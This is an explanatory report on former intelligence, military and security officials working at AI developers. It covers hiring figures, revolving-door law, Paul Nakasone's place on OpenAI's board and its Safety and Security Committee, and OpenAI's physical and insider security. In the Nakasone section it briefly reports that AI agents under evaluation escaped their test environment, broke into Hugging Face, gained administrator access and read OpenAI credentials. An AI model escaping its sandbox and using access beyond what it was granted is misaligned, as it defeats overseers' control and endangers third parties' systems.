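# Former intelligence, military and government security officials in AI companies

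## Who is hired, for which jobs, and under what rules

AI developers, the companies that train leading AI models, now recruit from the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the police. In this report, a "security veteran" is anyone who worked for one of these or held another government security post before joining a company. Security veterans sit on the developers' boards, run their security departments, advise their executives and sell their products to the government. Most known cases are at two American firms, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude).

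Observers give two explanations for the hiring. One is that foreign states and rivals want to steal AI models, and many of the people who know how to stop them learned it in government. The other is that the appointments show government alignment, meaning that a company's choices follow the wishes of its government. (This is unrelated to the technical problem of aligning AI systems.) Both explanations can be true of the same company, and even of the same person.

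### How many people

The figures in circulation on counterintelligence hiring come from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. Reuters compiled them in November 2026, and *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) repeated them. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence functions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI models run on, hired 16 in 2026. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000.

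Anthropic and OpenAI each more than doubled their intake in a year, with six weeks of 2026 left. The totals are still small, at 71 people in 2026 across three companies that employ thousands.

These numbers depend heavily on how a data firm decides which jobs count as counterintelligence. The label could cover anything from hunting for a planted agent to tracking foreign hackers from a desk, and a job title does not show whether its holder ever worked for a government. Ma writes of people hired, while Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about the rush for "mole hunters", describes the same figures as recruitment, which could mean job openings. The counts also leave out directors, outside advisers and sales staff, as well as veterans who start their own technology companies, like the former CIA officer in Bloomberg Government's *Tech-Savvy Spies Step Out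 of the Shadows and Into the Boardroom* (2026).

Job advertisements show more clearly what the companies want. In early 2024, according to Huxiu, OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. By November 2026 it wanted a senior global security investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, at a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000 plus shares. Anthropic offered $320,000 to $405,000 for a threat-intelligence engineer who could write production-quality code and had deep, demonstrable knowledge of a particular state or advanced criminal hacking group. Huxiu concludes that companies have to poach such people from intelligence and law enforcement. That fits OpenAI's 2026 post, which required a clearance, better than Anthropic's, since an engineer could have learned the same skills at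 a commercial security firm.

Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk-management company, told Reuters that demand for people with relevant experience exceeds the supply. He has a business interest in saying so, but OpenAI's rising pay also suggests a shortage.

Doubts about government help may also increase companies' demand for their own counterintelligence staff. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they help companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives call the help one-sided. The Trump administration has also disbanded a joint Justice and Commerce strike force against technology theft, according to a New York Times investigation cited in IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026).

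### Four kinds of role

What a veteran can change inside a company depends on the post.

A board director votes on a company's largest decisions, including who runs it, and can question executives about security, but does not manage daily work. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (the US agency for electronic eavesdropping and code-breaking), sits on OpenAI's board.

Security executives and investigators have narrower but more immediate power. They decide who may enter which room, which devices staff may use and whether to open an investigation. One such executive is Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's global head of corporate security, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Security teams tend to have no authority over top executives. A recruiter of security staff told Huxiu's readers that these teams have no veto and that executives do what they like. A former security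 chief at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, estimated from personal impression, not a survey, that 90 percent of companies ignore the risk of a foreign intelligence service getting close to an executive.

Outside advisers can warn, recommend and introduce people, but the company makes the decisions and is free to ignore them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA, sits on the national security advisory council that Anthropic set up in 2025.

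A government-sales or policy lead instead influences which agencies the company pursues, what it offers them and on what terms. One example is Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army who works in OpenAI's defense business. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) ranks winning government contracts above espionage as a motive for such hiring. In its account, AI companies facing a fall in their market value want contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so they are poaching former senior officials who can both win those contracts and reassure the administration.

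The Revelio counts are therefore mainly evidence about protection against theft. They cover the investigators and engineers but miss most of the people whose appointments could be evidence about government alignment. No comparable count exists for directors, advisers and heads of sales.

### What there is to steal, and who wants it

An AI developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the research or computing time that produced it. Because the weights are files, a thief can copy them while the owner keeps the originals and perhaps notices nothing.

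Research methods are worth stealing too. A rival who learns how a developer prepares its data, arranges its chips or trains its models can build something similar, and an employee can take much of this knowledge out of the building just by remembering it. Plans are also worth stealing, including release dates, chip orders, salaries and negotiating positions.

Most of the known losses have been of this softer kind. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI infrastructure, including the design of its specialized chips, to benefit companies linked to the Chinese state. The FBI called the conviction the first for AI-related economic espionage in the United States, according to *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question*, an opinion piece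 in Splice Today. In early 2023 a hacker broke into a forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details of the company's AI designs, but did not reach the systems that stored and trained the models.

A test at Anthropic had a similar result. The security firm Cathedral, which takes part in Anthropic's program for finding vulnerabilities, attacked the third-party software that Anthropic uses for personnel, customer records and IT. Huxiu reports that within 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agents had reached meeting notes, pay data and internal messages about the most advanced models. Anthropic said that the test touched only a limited set of systems and did not touch model weights or code.

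A December 2026 New York Times investigation, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, named the thieves as China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors, according to IANS's summary. Their capabilities differ enormously. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published a five-level scale that ranks a developer's defenses by the strongest attacker they can probably keep from stealing the model weights.

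| RAND security level | Attacker that the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organizations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 is partly how badly a state wants the weights. A hacking agency on a routine operation may move on to another target if it meets resistance, but one with orders from the top will spend years and may combine hacking with bribery, blackmail or a planted employee. Government experience could matter most against this second kind of opponent, because few people in private business have ever worked against one.

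### Insiders, need-to-know and clearances

An insider threat is harm done by someone with legitimate access. The insider may be a plant, someone who has been bribed or coerced, an employee with a grudge, or just careless. Anthropic described two of these dangers to investors in a filing with the US securities regulator before its shares began trading in November 2026. The company said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, as Constantin reported.

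Insider-risk investigators at both companies do much of their work with software that pools security logs, detects sensitive files leaving the network and flags employees whose behavior suddenly changes. For example, someone who normally opens ten documents a day will set off an alarm by opening a thousand in one night. Somebody then has to find out why, and Anthropic's advertisement for an insider-risk investigator mentions "sensitive interviews" with employees.

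Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and stopping spying by foreign states or rivals, including their attempts to recruit employees. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach rarely begins with a request for secrets. It may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. The warning signs Ma lists are fairly ordinary: a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep things quiet. Most of these signs don't appear in log files, which is a fair argument for employing people with first-hand experience of how spies recruit.

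It also involves the company in its employees' private lives. Michael Evanoff, a former assistant secretary of state who is now chief security officer at the camera company Verkada, recommends that firms whose work touches national security check applicants' finances, social ties and social media. He would add a polygraph test where necessary and repeat the financial checks after hiring. Intelligence agencies vet their own staff similarly.

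Compartmentalization, also called need-to-know, gives each employee only the information their job requires, which limits the damage any one insider can do. OpenAI has "tented spaces", areas or projects open only to staff cleared for them. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, writes that Meta's advanced AI lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The drawback is that researchers cannot correct or borrow from each other's work if they cannot see it.

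A security clearance is different from permission to enter a tented space, though people use the word "cleared" for both. A clearance is the US government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information up to a certain level, such as secret or top secret. The holder also needs a work-related reason to see a particular document. An AI company cannot issue a clearance. An agency has to sponsor the person, either directly or through a contractor that does classified work.

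An official's access to secrets ends with their government job, but by long-standing practice a new sponsor can restore their eligibility within about two years without repeating the investigation. Some former officials keep an active clearance because they still advise an agency or move to a cleared contractor. The duty to protect secrets is permanent. A veteran may know from classified work exactly how a foreign intelligence service recruits engineers, but be unable to tell most colleagues how they know it, or even that they do.

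### The rules on leaving government

The "revolving door" is the movement of people between government jobs and the companies those jobs involve regulating or buying from. US law mostly restricts former officials' dealings with the government on behalf of a new employer, and seldom restricts where they work.

The main statute is section 207 of the federal criminal code, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*. Congress added stricter rules for the Pentagon in section 1045 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018, which took effect on December 12, 2017. Crowell & Moring's *Is the Revolving Door Sticking?* (2018) describes the section's two tiers, which depend on rank. The table combines the rules from both laws.

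| Law | Former official | What the official may not do for a new employer | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 207 | Anyone from the executive branch | Try to influence federal officials on a matter involving specific parties that the person worked on personally and substantially | Life |
| Section 207 | Anyone from the executive branch | The same, for a matter that was pending under the person's responsibility in the last year of service | Two years |
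| Section 207 | Senior officials, including generals and admirals | Approach their former department for official action on any matter | One year |
| Section 207 | Cabinet secretaries and a few others | The same, and approach top appointees anywhere in the executive branch | Two years |
| Section 1045 | One- and two-star officers and civilian equivalents | Lobby the executive branch on Defense Department matters | One year |
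| Section 1045 | Officers of three stars or more and civilian equivalents | The same | Two years |

A three-star general who worked on a contract with an AI developer can usually retire and start work at that developer at once. However, a procurement law bars people who held certain roles in awarding or managing a contract worth more than $10 million from taking pay from the contractor for a year. Under separate rules, the general may never try to influence a federal official about that contract for the company, may not ask their old department for anything on the company's behalf for one year, and may not lobby the executive branch on defense matters for two years.

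The general has a good deal of freedom inside the company. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq, section 207 restricts contacts with the government but, with one exception, not advice behind the scenes. The statute has more than one exception. It also restricts advice on ongoing trade or treaty negotiations, advice to foreign governments that want to influence US decisions, and advice on an agency's contracts from people whom a private company had lent to that agency. None of these would stop a former official from redesigning an AI developer's security or explaining to its executives how officials at an agency think.

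The lifetime ban is also narrow, applying only to matters with specific parties, such as a contract, an investigation or a lawsuit. An official who wrote a general policy on the military use of AI could later argue about that policy on a developer's behalf, once any cooling-off period had passed. An exception that might suit AI companies allows former officials to give the government purely scientific or technological information, under procedures that the agency accepts.

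Section 1045 closes part of the gap because its definition of lobbying includes behind-the-scenes work in support of a direct contact, as the law firm Wiley explained in *2018 NDAA Imposes Sweeping New Revolving Door Restrictions on Lobbying Activities*. The hypothetical general could not prepare a briefing for a colleague to use in lobbying the Pentagon. As Holland & Knight (2018) pointed out, the section does not bar lobbying Congress, which sets the defense budget. It also does not cover people whose careers were at the CIA or the FBI, since those agencies, unlike the National Security Agency, are not part of the Defense Department.

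It was unclear from the start whether a former official's violation could cost the employer its eligibility for government contracts, according to another Wiley alert, *Strict New DOD Revolving Door Prohibitions Effective Now*. In March 2020, the Pentagon issued an instruction on applying the section, Inside Defense reported.

Section 207 also bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years and former House members for one. Roy Blunt, who sits on Anthropic's advisory council alongside Cohen, left the Senate in January 2023, so his two-year ban had ended before the council existed.

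Most of the people in the Revelio counts probably never held a senior rank. Only the two bans on particular matters are likely to apply to a former FBI agent or mid-level analyst who now investigates leaks at OpenAI, and internal investigations seldom involve lobbying.

The law is much stricter about work for foreign governments. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the head of each intelligence agency designates the posts with access to especially sensitive sources and methods. For 30 months after leaving such a post, a person may not work for a foreign government on national security, intelligence, military or internal-security matters. For China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria, the ban is permanent, but it applies only to people who held a designated post after the agencies updated their rules under a 2022 amendment. An agency head can waive either ban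 for up to five years at a time after finding that the waiver would not harm national security. Former staff must report such work when they accept it and every year afterwards, with no end date. A knowing violation carries up to five years in prison, and anyone who deliberately fails to report loses their clearance. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Issuance of Intelligence Community Directive 712* (2023) explains how agencies should apply these rules, and the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on Former Members of the Armed Forces Accepting Post-service Employment* sets a similar limit for former service members.

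These rules restrict work for foreign governments, so they don't prevent a CIA officer from joining an American AI developer, but they could affect what the officer does there. The intelligence rule covers indirect employment and "any provision of advice or services" to a foreign government, and it extends to companies that such a government controls or finances in major part. A minority stake held by a Gulf state's investment fund would probably not bring a developer under the rule. A former officer who helped the developer install an AI system for a foreign defense ministry might well need a waiver. The law allows former staff to ask their old agency for a written opinion beforehand.

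There is little evidence from outside the United States. The nearest European parallel is at ASML, which makes machines for producing chips and does not train leading AI models. Its head of geopolitics and global advocacy, Sebastian Reyn, was a senior official in Dutch defense intelligence until August 2024 and started at ASML in September, according to INSEAD's *Sebastian Reyn*. He advises the management board and runs the company's advocacy in Europe, the United States and Asia, so his job is closer to policy than to counterintelligence. Governments also recruit. Zero Day's *UAE Recruiting US Personnel Displaced by DOGE to Work on AI* describes an Emirati general's offer to move a whole Pentagon technology team to Abu Dhabi to work on AI for the UAE's defense ministry.

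## Paul Nakasone on OpenAI's board

Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board on June 13, 2024, four months after leaving his posts as director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and commander of US Cyber Command, which defends American military networks and attacks those of adversaries. One officer holds both posts, and Nakasone had held them since May 2018. Donald Trump chose him, Joe Biden kept him on, and he became Cyber Command's longest-serving leader.

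On February 2, 2024, Nakasone handed leadership of the NSA and US Cyber Command to General Timothy Haugh, according to Lennon in *OpenAI Appoints Former NSA Director Paul Nakasone to Board of Directors*. Under Nakasone, the NSA opened an unclassified Cybersecurity Collaboration Center to work with private companies, and in September 2023 it announced an Artificial Intelligence Security Center. He had therefore dealt with AI security in government before he joined OpenAI's board.

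Nakasone also joined Vanderbilt University after leaving the Army. The university's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) lists him as founding director of its Institute of National Defense, a research professor of engineering and a special adviser to the chancellor.

### The company he joined

In November 2023, OpenAI's board abruptly fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors responsible lost their seats. After an outside investigation, the new board restored Altman's board seat in March 2024 and declared full confidence in him. Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024) describes Nakasone as one of many new directors who joined after that upheaval.

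The other crisis was about safety. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, and Jan Leike resigned. They had led a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike accused the company of neglecting its safety culture in favor of "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. On May 28 the board created a Safety and Security Committee, and 16 days later it appointed Nakasone, a retired general, to the committee.

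Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* presented the appointment as part of an effort to convince skeptics that OpenAI was taking enough care with its models. The appointment was at best a partial answer to Leike. He had included security in a list of neglected subjects, but his own field was alignment, the problem of getting advanced models to do what people intend. A career in electronic intelligence and cyber operations prepares someone to keep attackers out rather than to work on alignment.

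OpenAI (2024) gave two reasons for choosing Nakasone, both about cybersecurity. He would help protect the supercomputers that train its models, the model weights and customers' data. He would also help the company work out how AI can detect and respond to cyberattacks, for instance on hospitals, schools and banks. The announcement did not mention government contracts. In his own statement, Nakasone said that OpenAI's dedication to its mission fitted his values and his experience of public service, and that he looked forward to helping make artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) safe and beneficial.

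OpenAI could get NSA expertise without filling a board seat. When it set up the committee, OpenAI (2024) said that it would consult John Carlin and Rob Joyce, and that Joyce already advised it on security. Joyce had run the NSA's cybersecurity work under Nakasone until early that year, and Carlin had headed the Justice Department's national security division. Unlike them, Nakasone had a vote on the board, and his name was known to senators and generals.

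### What one director can do about security

Suppose OpenAI's security staff want to cut how many researchers can access the model weights, and the heads of research object that this would slow their work. Nakasone can't order a solution, but he can ask which attackers the present setup would stop, press for an outside test and support the extra spending. On the committee, he can argue for delaying a release until OpenAI fixes the problem. If the chief executive kept ignoring the board, Nakasone could vote for a replacement.

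Directors do not normally log in to internal systems or read users' conversations. They depend on what executives tell them, unless the board hires someone independent to check. Other directors also far outnumber Nakasone. OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight directors of its nonprofit in mid-2026, and three more joined between July and September.

### From advice to the power to halt a release

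Nakasone's formal influence on security comes mainly through the Safety and Security Committee, whose powers have grown since he joined it.

| Date | Directors on the committee | Power over new models |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Sam Altman; Nakasone from June | Recommend measures to the full board |
| September 2024 | Zico Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | Delay a release, along with the full board, until the company deals with safety concerns |
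| October 2025 | Kolter remains chair | Require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds |

OpenAI named Taylor, who chairs the board, as chair of the original committee and Altman as one of the four directors leading it, though press reports in 2024 often said that Altman led it. Five of the company's technical and policy staff also sat on the committee. Altman was therefore helping to supervise his own decisions as chief executive, and the committee could only advise a board on which he also sat.

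Nakasone joined a little over two weeks into the committee's first task, a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI published the resulting recommendations in September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) and said it was adopting them. Altman and Taylor left the committee, and Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board in August, took over as chair. Fortune (2024) described the committee's role as moving from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations and delaying launches.

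The security measures that came out of the review are the closest thing to public evidence of Nakasone's work. OpenAI said it was extending compartmentalization and hiring more people for its round-the-clock security teams. It was also considering an industry center where AI developers would share intelligence about attackers, as banks and power companies have done for years. Nakasone, as a former NSA director, might well have proposed all of this, but so might Joyce or Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, who sat on the original committee.

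The present arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized to make raising money easier. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and the committee is part of the Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and made the committee's authority part of their terms. Besides the power to halt releases, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) provides for a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of shareholders "or any other interest".

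That wording gives the committee strong formal authority, and Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter's role became more important with the two agreements. The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. At the time of the reorganization, every Foundation director except Kolter, including Nakasone, also sat on the company's board. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley argues that this overlap significantly undermines the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors. Hedley, who helped organize the opposition to the reorganization, still saw the committee's power to halt releases as a positive.

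*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit must, within a year, have a second director besides Kolter who does not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, appears to have filled that position in September 2026. He also joined the committee.

Christiano has a closer tie to the government than Nakasone, because he has not left it. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models. The Foundation says he will stay out of the center's work on OpenAI and all of its model evaluations. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) says that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control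 of AI to an acceptable level. It also says that the world should judge developers by behavior that outsiders can verify.

### The committee's known decisions

Outsiders can verify very little about the committee. It reviewed the safety tests of o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that criticized the reorganization, quotes this testimony as encouraging but says that details of when and why the committee used its powers are missing.

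No decision, vote or proposal by Nakasone personally has been made public. Kolter spoke of what "we" had done, and OpenAI credits the committee as a whole in its announcements.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems and read hundreds of its stored credentials. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

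The committee is overseeing the investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs, and found no public evidence that its part-time members have their own staff. Nakasone may have heard nothing until July, so the episode is weak evidence about him. But having a former NSA director on the board did not guarantee that OpenAI would notice intruders in its own network.

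### Snowden's argument

Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked many of the agency's documents in 2013 and has lived in Russia since, attacked the appointment the day after OpenAI announced it. He told people never to trust OpenAI or its products, wrote that there was only one reason to appoint an NSA director, and called the choice "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision to put a former NSA director*).

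Snowden did not name the reason or set out his steps. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. The NSA has carried out mass surveillance.
2. Nakasone led the NSA and defended Section 702, one of its main surveillance powers.
3. OpenAI holds intimate information about its users.
4. So OpenAI appointed Nakasone to help the government watch those users.

Good evidence supports the claim about the NSA. Snowden's documents showed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorized this.

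Nakasone's own record is more mixed. The bulk program ended in 2015, before he took over, and the NSA stopped using its smaller replacement in 2019, under his command. But in a December 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, he confirmed that the agency was buying records of Americans' internet traffic from commercial sellers, which it did without warrants. Jay Peters of The Verge noted that Nakasone also wrote an op-ed in favor of renewing Section 702 before he left the agency. Congress renewed it in April 2024.

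Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate warrant for each target. The collection also includes messages Americans exchange with those targets, and agencies can search it for information about Americans under certain conditions, usually without a warrant.

One would expect an NSA director to defend a law that so much of the agency's intelligence depends on. The op-ed is good evidence that Nakasone thinks the government should have this power, but much weaker evidence about whether he would help the government go beyond it.

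OpenAI holds sensitive data about its users, who ask ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, often in more detail than they would type into a search engine. OpenAI listed customer data among the things Nakasone would help protect.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the government can get OpenAI's data without an ally on the board. Criminal investigators can obtain a user's conversations with a judge's warrant. In national security cases, the FBI can demand basic subscriber records from communications companies without going to a judge first, and can usually forbid them to disclose the demand.

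Section 702 itself applies to foreigners abroad, who make up most of ChatGPT's users. It covers companies that store or process other people's data as well as phone and email services, and the 2024 renewal further widened the definition of covered companies. OpenAI very probably falls under it. Refusing an order is difficult. Yahoo fought one under an earlier version of the law and lost in 2008, after the government had asked a court to fine it $250,000 a day.

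A director friendly to the government would therefore matter mostly for things the government cannot compel. Handing over conversations as a favor would be risky, because federal law generally forbids online services from voluntarily giving the government the contents of users' messages, except in emergencies and a few other cases. A secret arrangement would also need engineers and probably lawyers, any of whom could expose it, as Edward Snowden exposed the NSA's surveillance programs.

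A narrower worry remains. The board can influence lawful decisions that affect how much data the government can get from OpenAI, such as how long the company keeps conversations, whether it encrypts them so that its own staff cannot read them, and how hard it fights an order that seems too broad. Nakasone spent almost six years running the NSA, which depends on such data, and he might lean toward the government on these questions without being part of any plot. The 2025 rule that directors may consider only the mission should prevent this, but a director could sincerely believe that helping American intelligence benefits humanity.

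If Nakasone did have this effect, OpenAI might eventually store conversations for longer or challenge fewer government orders. Snowden posted one day after the appointment, so he could not have had evidence of either change and was making a prediction based on Nakasone's career.

The weakest part of Snowden's criticism is his claim that there was "only one reason" to appoint Nakasone. OpenAI had an obvious motive to protect its model weights, and winning over officials in Washington would have been another reason to want Nakasone. Snowden may see little benefit in hiring a general to guard the weights, since in April 2023 he criticized OpenAI for refusing to give the public access to them and to its training data.

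### The revolving door and the defenders' reply

In Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that favors military restraint, reporter Stavroula Pabst argued that the appointment was another example of the revolving door between the security agencies and the technology industry, and that it would help make the military use of AI seem normal. This objection would hold even if OpenAI never passed any conversations to the NSA. Pabst cited American military and intelligence contracts with major technology firms between 2019 and 2022, which had ceilings of at least $53 billion in total. (A ceiling is the most that the government may spend under a contract, and actual spending can be far lower.) Earlier in 2024, OpenAI had removed a ban on military uses from its published policies, and it was already working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity tools.

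Pabst expected a more militarized OpenAI, and the company later signed a contract with the Pentagon. The contract does not show that Nakasone caused the shift toward military work, which had already started when OpenAI dropped its ban on such work months before he joined. His appointment could have resulted from that shift or sped it up. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the Pentagon contract.

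The cooling-off rules for senior officers also barred Nakasone from lobbying the Pentagon for OpenAI until about February 2026, though the company could still mention his name to anyone.

Defenders of the appointment point first to the threat from attackers. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Axios that Nakasone was a "huge get" for OpenAI and that nobody in the security community was more respected. Warner cited Nakasone's knowledge of cybersecurity, election security and competition with China, and said he was realistic about China being "a different kind of challenge". Warner was well informed but hardly neutral, since his committee oversees the NSA and he had watched Nakasone's work closely for years.

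The reasoning behind this reply is sound but incomplete. Nakasone commanded one of the organizations that carry out attacks at the top of the RAND scale, so he should know how a government plans one, what it costs and what makes the planners give up. He would also know what to ask after an executive says the weights are safe, an assurance that directors from business might accept.

But an adviser such as Joyce could ask the same questions, and might have more recent technical knowledge than a four-star general. The defenders' case for a board seat rather than an advisory role must therefore depend on the authority of a director who votes on executives' jobs and sits on a committee that can stop a release.

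Amazon had made a similar appointment in September 2020, when Keith Alexander joined its board. Alexander directed the NSA from 2005 to 2014 and was the first head of Cyber Command. Snowden objected then too, joking that Amazon had named its voice assistant, Alexa, after Alexander. His objection had a stronger basis than in Nakasone's case, because Alexander had run the programs that Snowden exposed. But Alexander had been out of government for more than six years, longer than Nakasone had been when he joined OpenAI's board.

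In 2021 the NSA chose Amazon for a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon had won the CIA's cloud business in 2013, so it would have been a leading candidate even without Alexander. There is no public evidence that he passed customers' data to his old agency.

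## FBI and CIA veterans in OpenAI's security department

Nakasone can question OpenAI's executives about security, but other people do the daily work. Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran, joined the company in August 2025 and heads corporate security. That job mostly means protecting people and buildings, while a chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for defending computers and networks.

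### Who runs security

Mahairas was not the first FBI veteran on the corporate security team. *Patrick G*, a profile on the organization-chart website The Org, describes a vice-president of corporate security who joined OpenAI in 2023 and may have been Mahairas's predecessor. He had spent more than 20 years at the FBI before running security at LinkedIn, Lending Club and Twitter. According to The Org's *Daniel F*, a senior manager who arrived in July 2023 had been an FBI agent for two decades and had led work on collecting national security intelligence. The Org's *Mark J* describes a director of corporate security who had been a New York state trooper, an FBI supervisor and a security manager at Twitter. Such profiles go out of date, so they are better evidence of whom OpenAI hired than of who works there now.

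OpenAI was therefore hiring former FBI agents at least two years before Mahairas joined. Two of the three had already worked for other technology companies, and they may have learned some of what they know about spies there. In 2019, for example, US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with spying for Saudi Arabia.

OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, according to a Financial Times report of November 24, 2026 that Constantin summarizes. Constantin doesn't give names, numbers or job titles, so it is unclear what experience these hires bring. A former CIA case officer has persuaded foreigners to betray secrets and would know how a recruiter picks a target inside a company, while a former analyst might never have met a spy.

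Dane Stuckey is harder to classify as a former government security official. He became OpenAI's CISO in October 2024 after more than ten years at Palantir, including over six as its CISO, according to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*. Palantir sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies, but it is a private company, so working there does not qualify him. Digital Watch's *Dane Stuckey joins OpenAI as it boosts security for AI technologies* adds that he had worked in digital forensics in both commercial and government roles. The government work would qualify him if he did it as an agency employee rather than a contractor.

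For protecting model weights, it hardly matters whether someone worked for the government or for a contractor. Someone who ran security at Palantir had to keep foreign intelligence services away from government customers' data, which is closer to OpenAI's problem than most police work is. The difference matters more under the revolving-door laws, which do not apply to years spent at a contractor.

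Stuckey at first shared the CISO title with Matt Knight, as Maginative's *Former Palantir CISO Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI* reported. Knight, who joined in 2020 as OpenAI's first security hire, announced his resignation on January 26, 2026, according to Storyboard18 (2026). His resignation ended the arrangement, and it is unclear whether Stuckey still holds the title at the end of 2026.

Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, recently took over a major 2026 project to secure OpenAI's internal systems. He does not come from the FBI or CIA. In August he moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure, according to one of the people quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Rebuilding software systems takes engineers, whom a product executive can reassign but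 a former FBI agent running corporate security probably can't.

### From the front door to the network

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's internal controls comes from two Financial Times reports, one from July 2025 and one from November 2026.

OpenAI's offices have turnstiles, according to Constantin. A turnstile stops a stranger from getting in because an employee politely held the door, and it usually records who came in and when. The daily inconvenience is small, mainly a short queue and some trouble for anyone who has left a badge at home.

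Dataconomy (2025) reported that some areas also require a fingerprint, so a lost, stolen or borrowed badge is not enough to enter them. The scan takes a second or two, but employees have to trust the company with biometric data that they can't replace if a thief copies it.

Private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules, so visiting suppliers and job candidates have no reason to walk past researchers' screens and whiteboards, and have less chance to leave a microphone behind. Staff have to plan more, because if a meeting with an outside partner turns to confidential work, they must either stop or send the visitor out and move to a private room.

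These barriers work best against outsiders and do little to stop an employee whose badge and fingerprint open the door. The man charged over the listening device found at OpenAI in October 2026 was one of the company's own engineers.

Tented spaces are meant to limit what any one employee can leak. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes limits on who can see sensitive algorithms and who can discuss projects in shared parts of the office. If a foreign service bribes someone on one project, it gets access to that project but not the others. The limits also mean that researchers get less help from colleagues, and someone has to keep every access list up to date.

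Meta restricts access to the entire Menlo Park building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Unless Meta has also divided the lab internally, researchers inside may be able to talk more freely than people in OpenAI's shared offices, but a single dishonest employee could also learn about many projects. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, a rule that is stricter than it sounds because security staff usually find executives the hardest to refuse. Intelligence agencies likewise do not grant access to secrets on the basis of rank alone.

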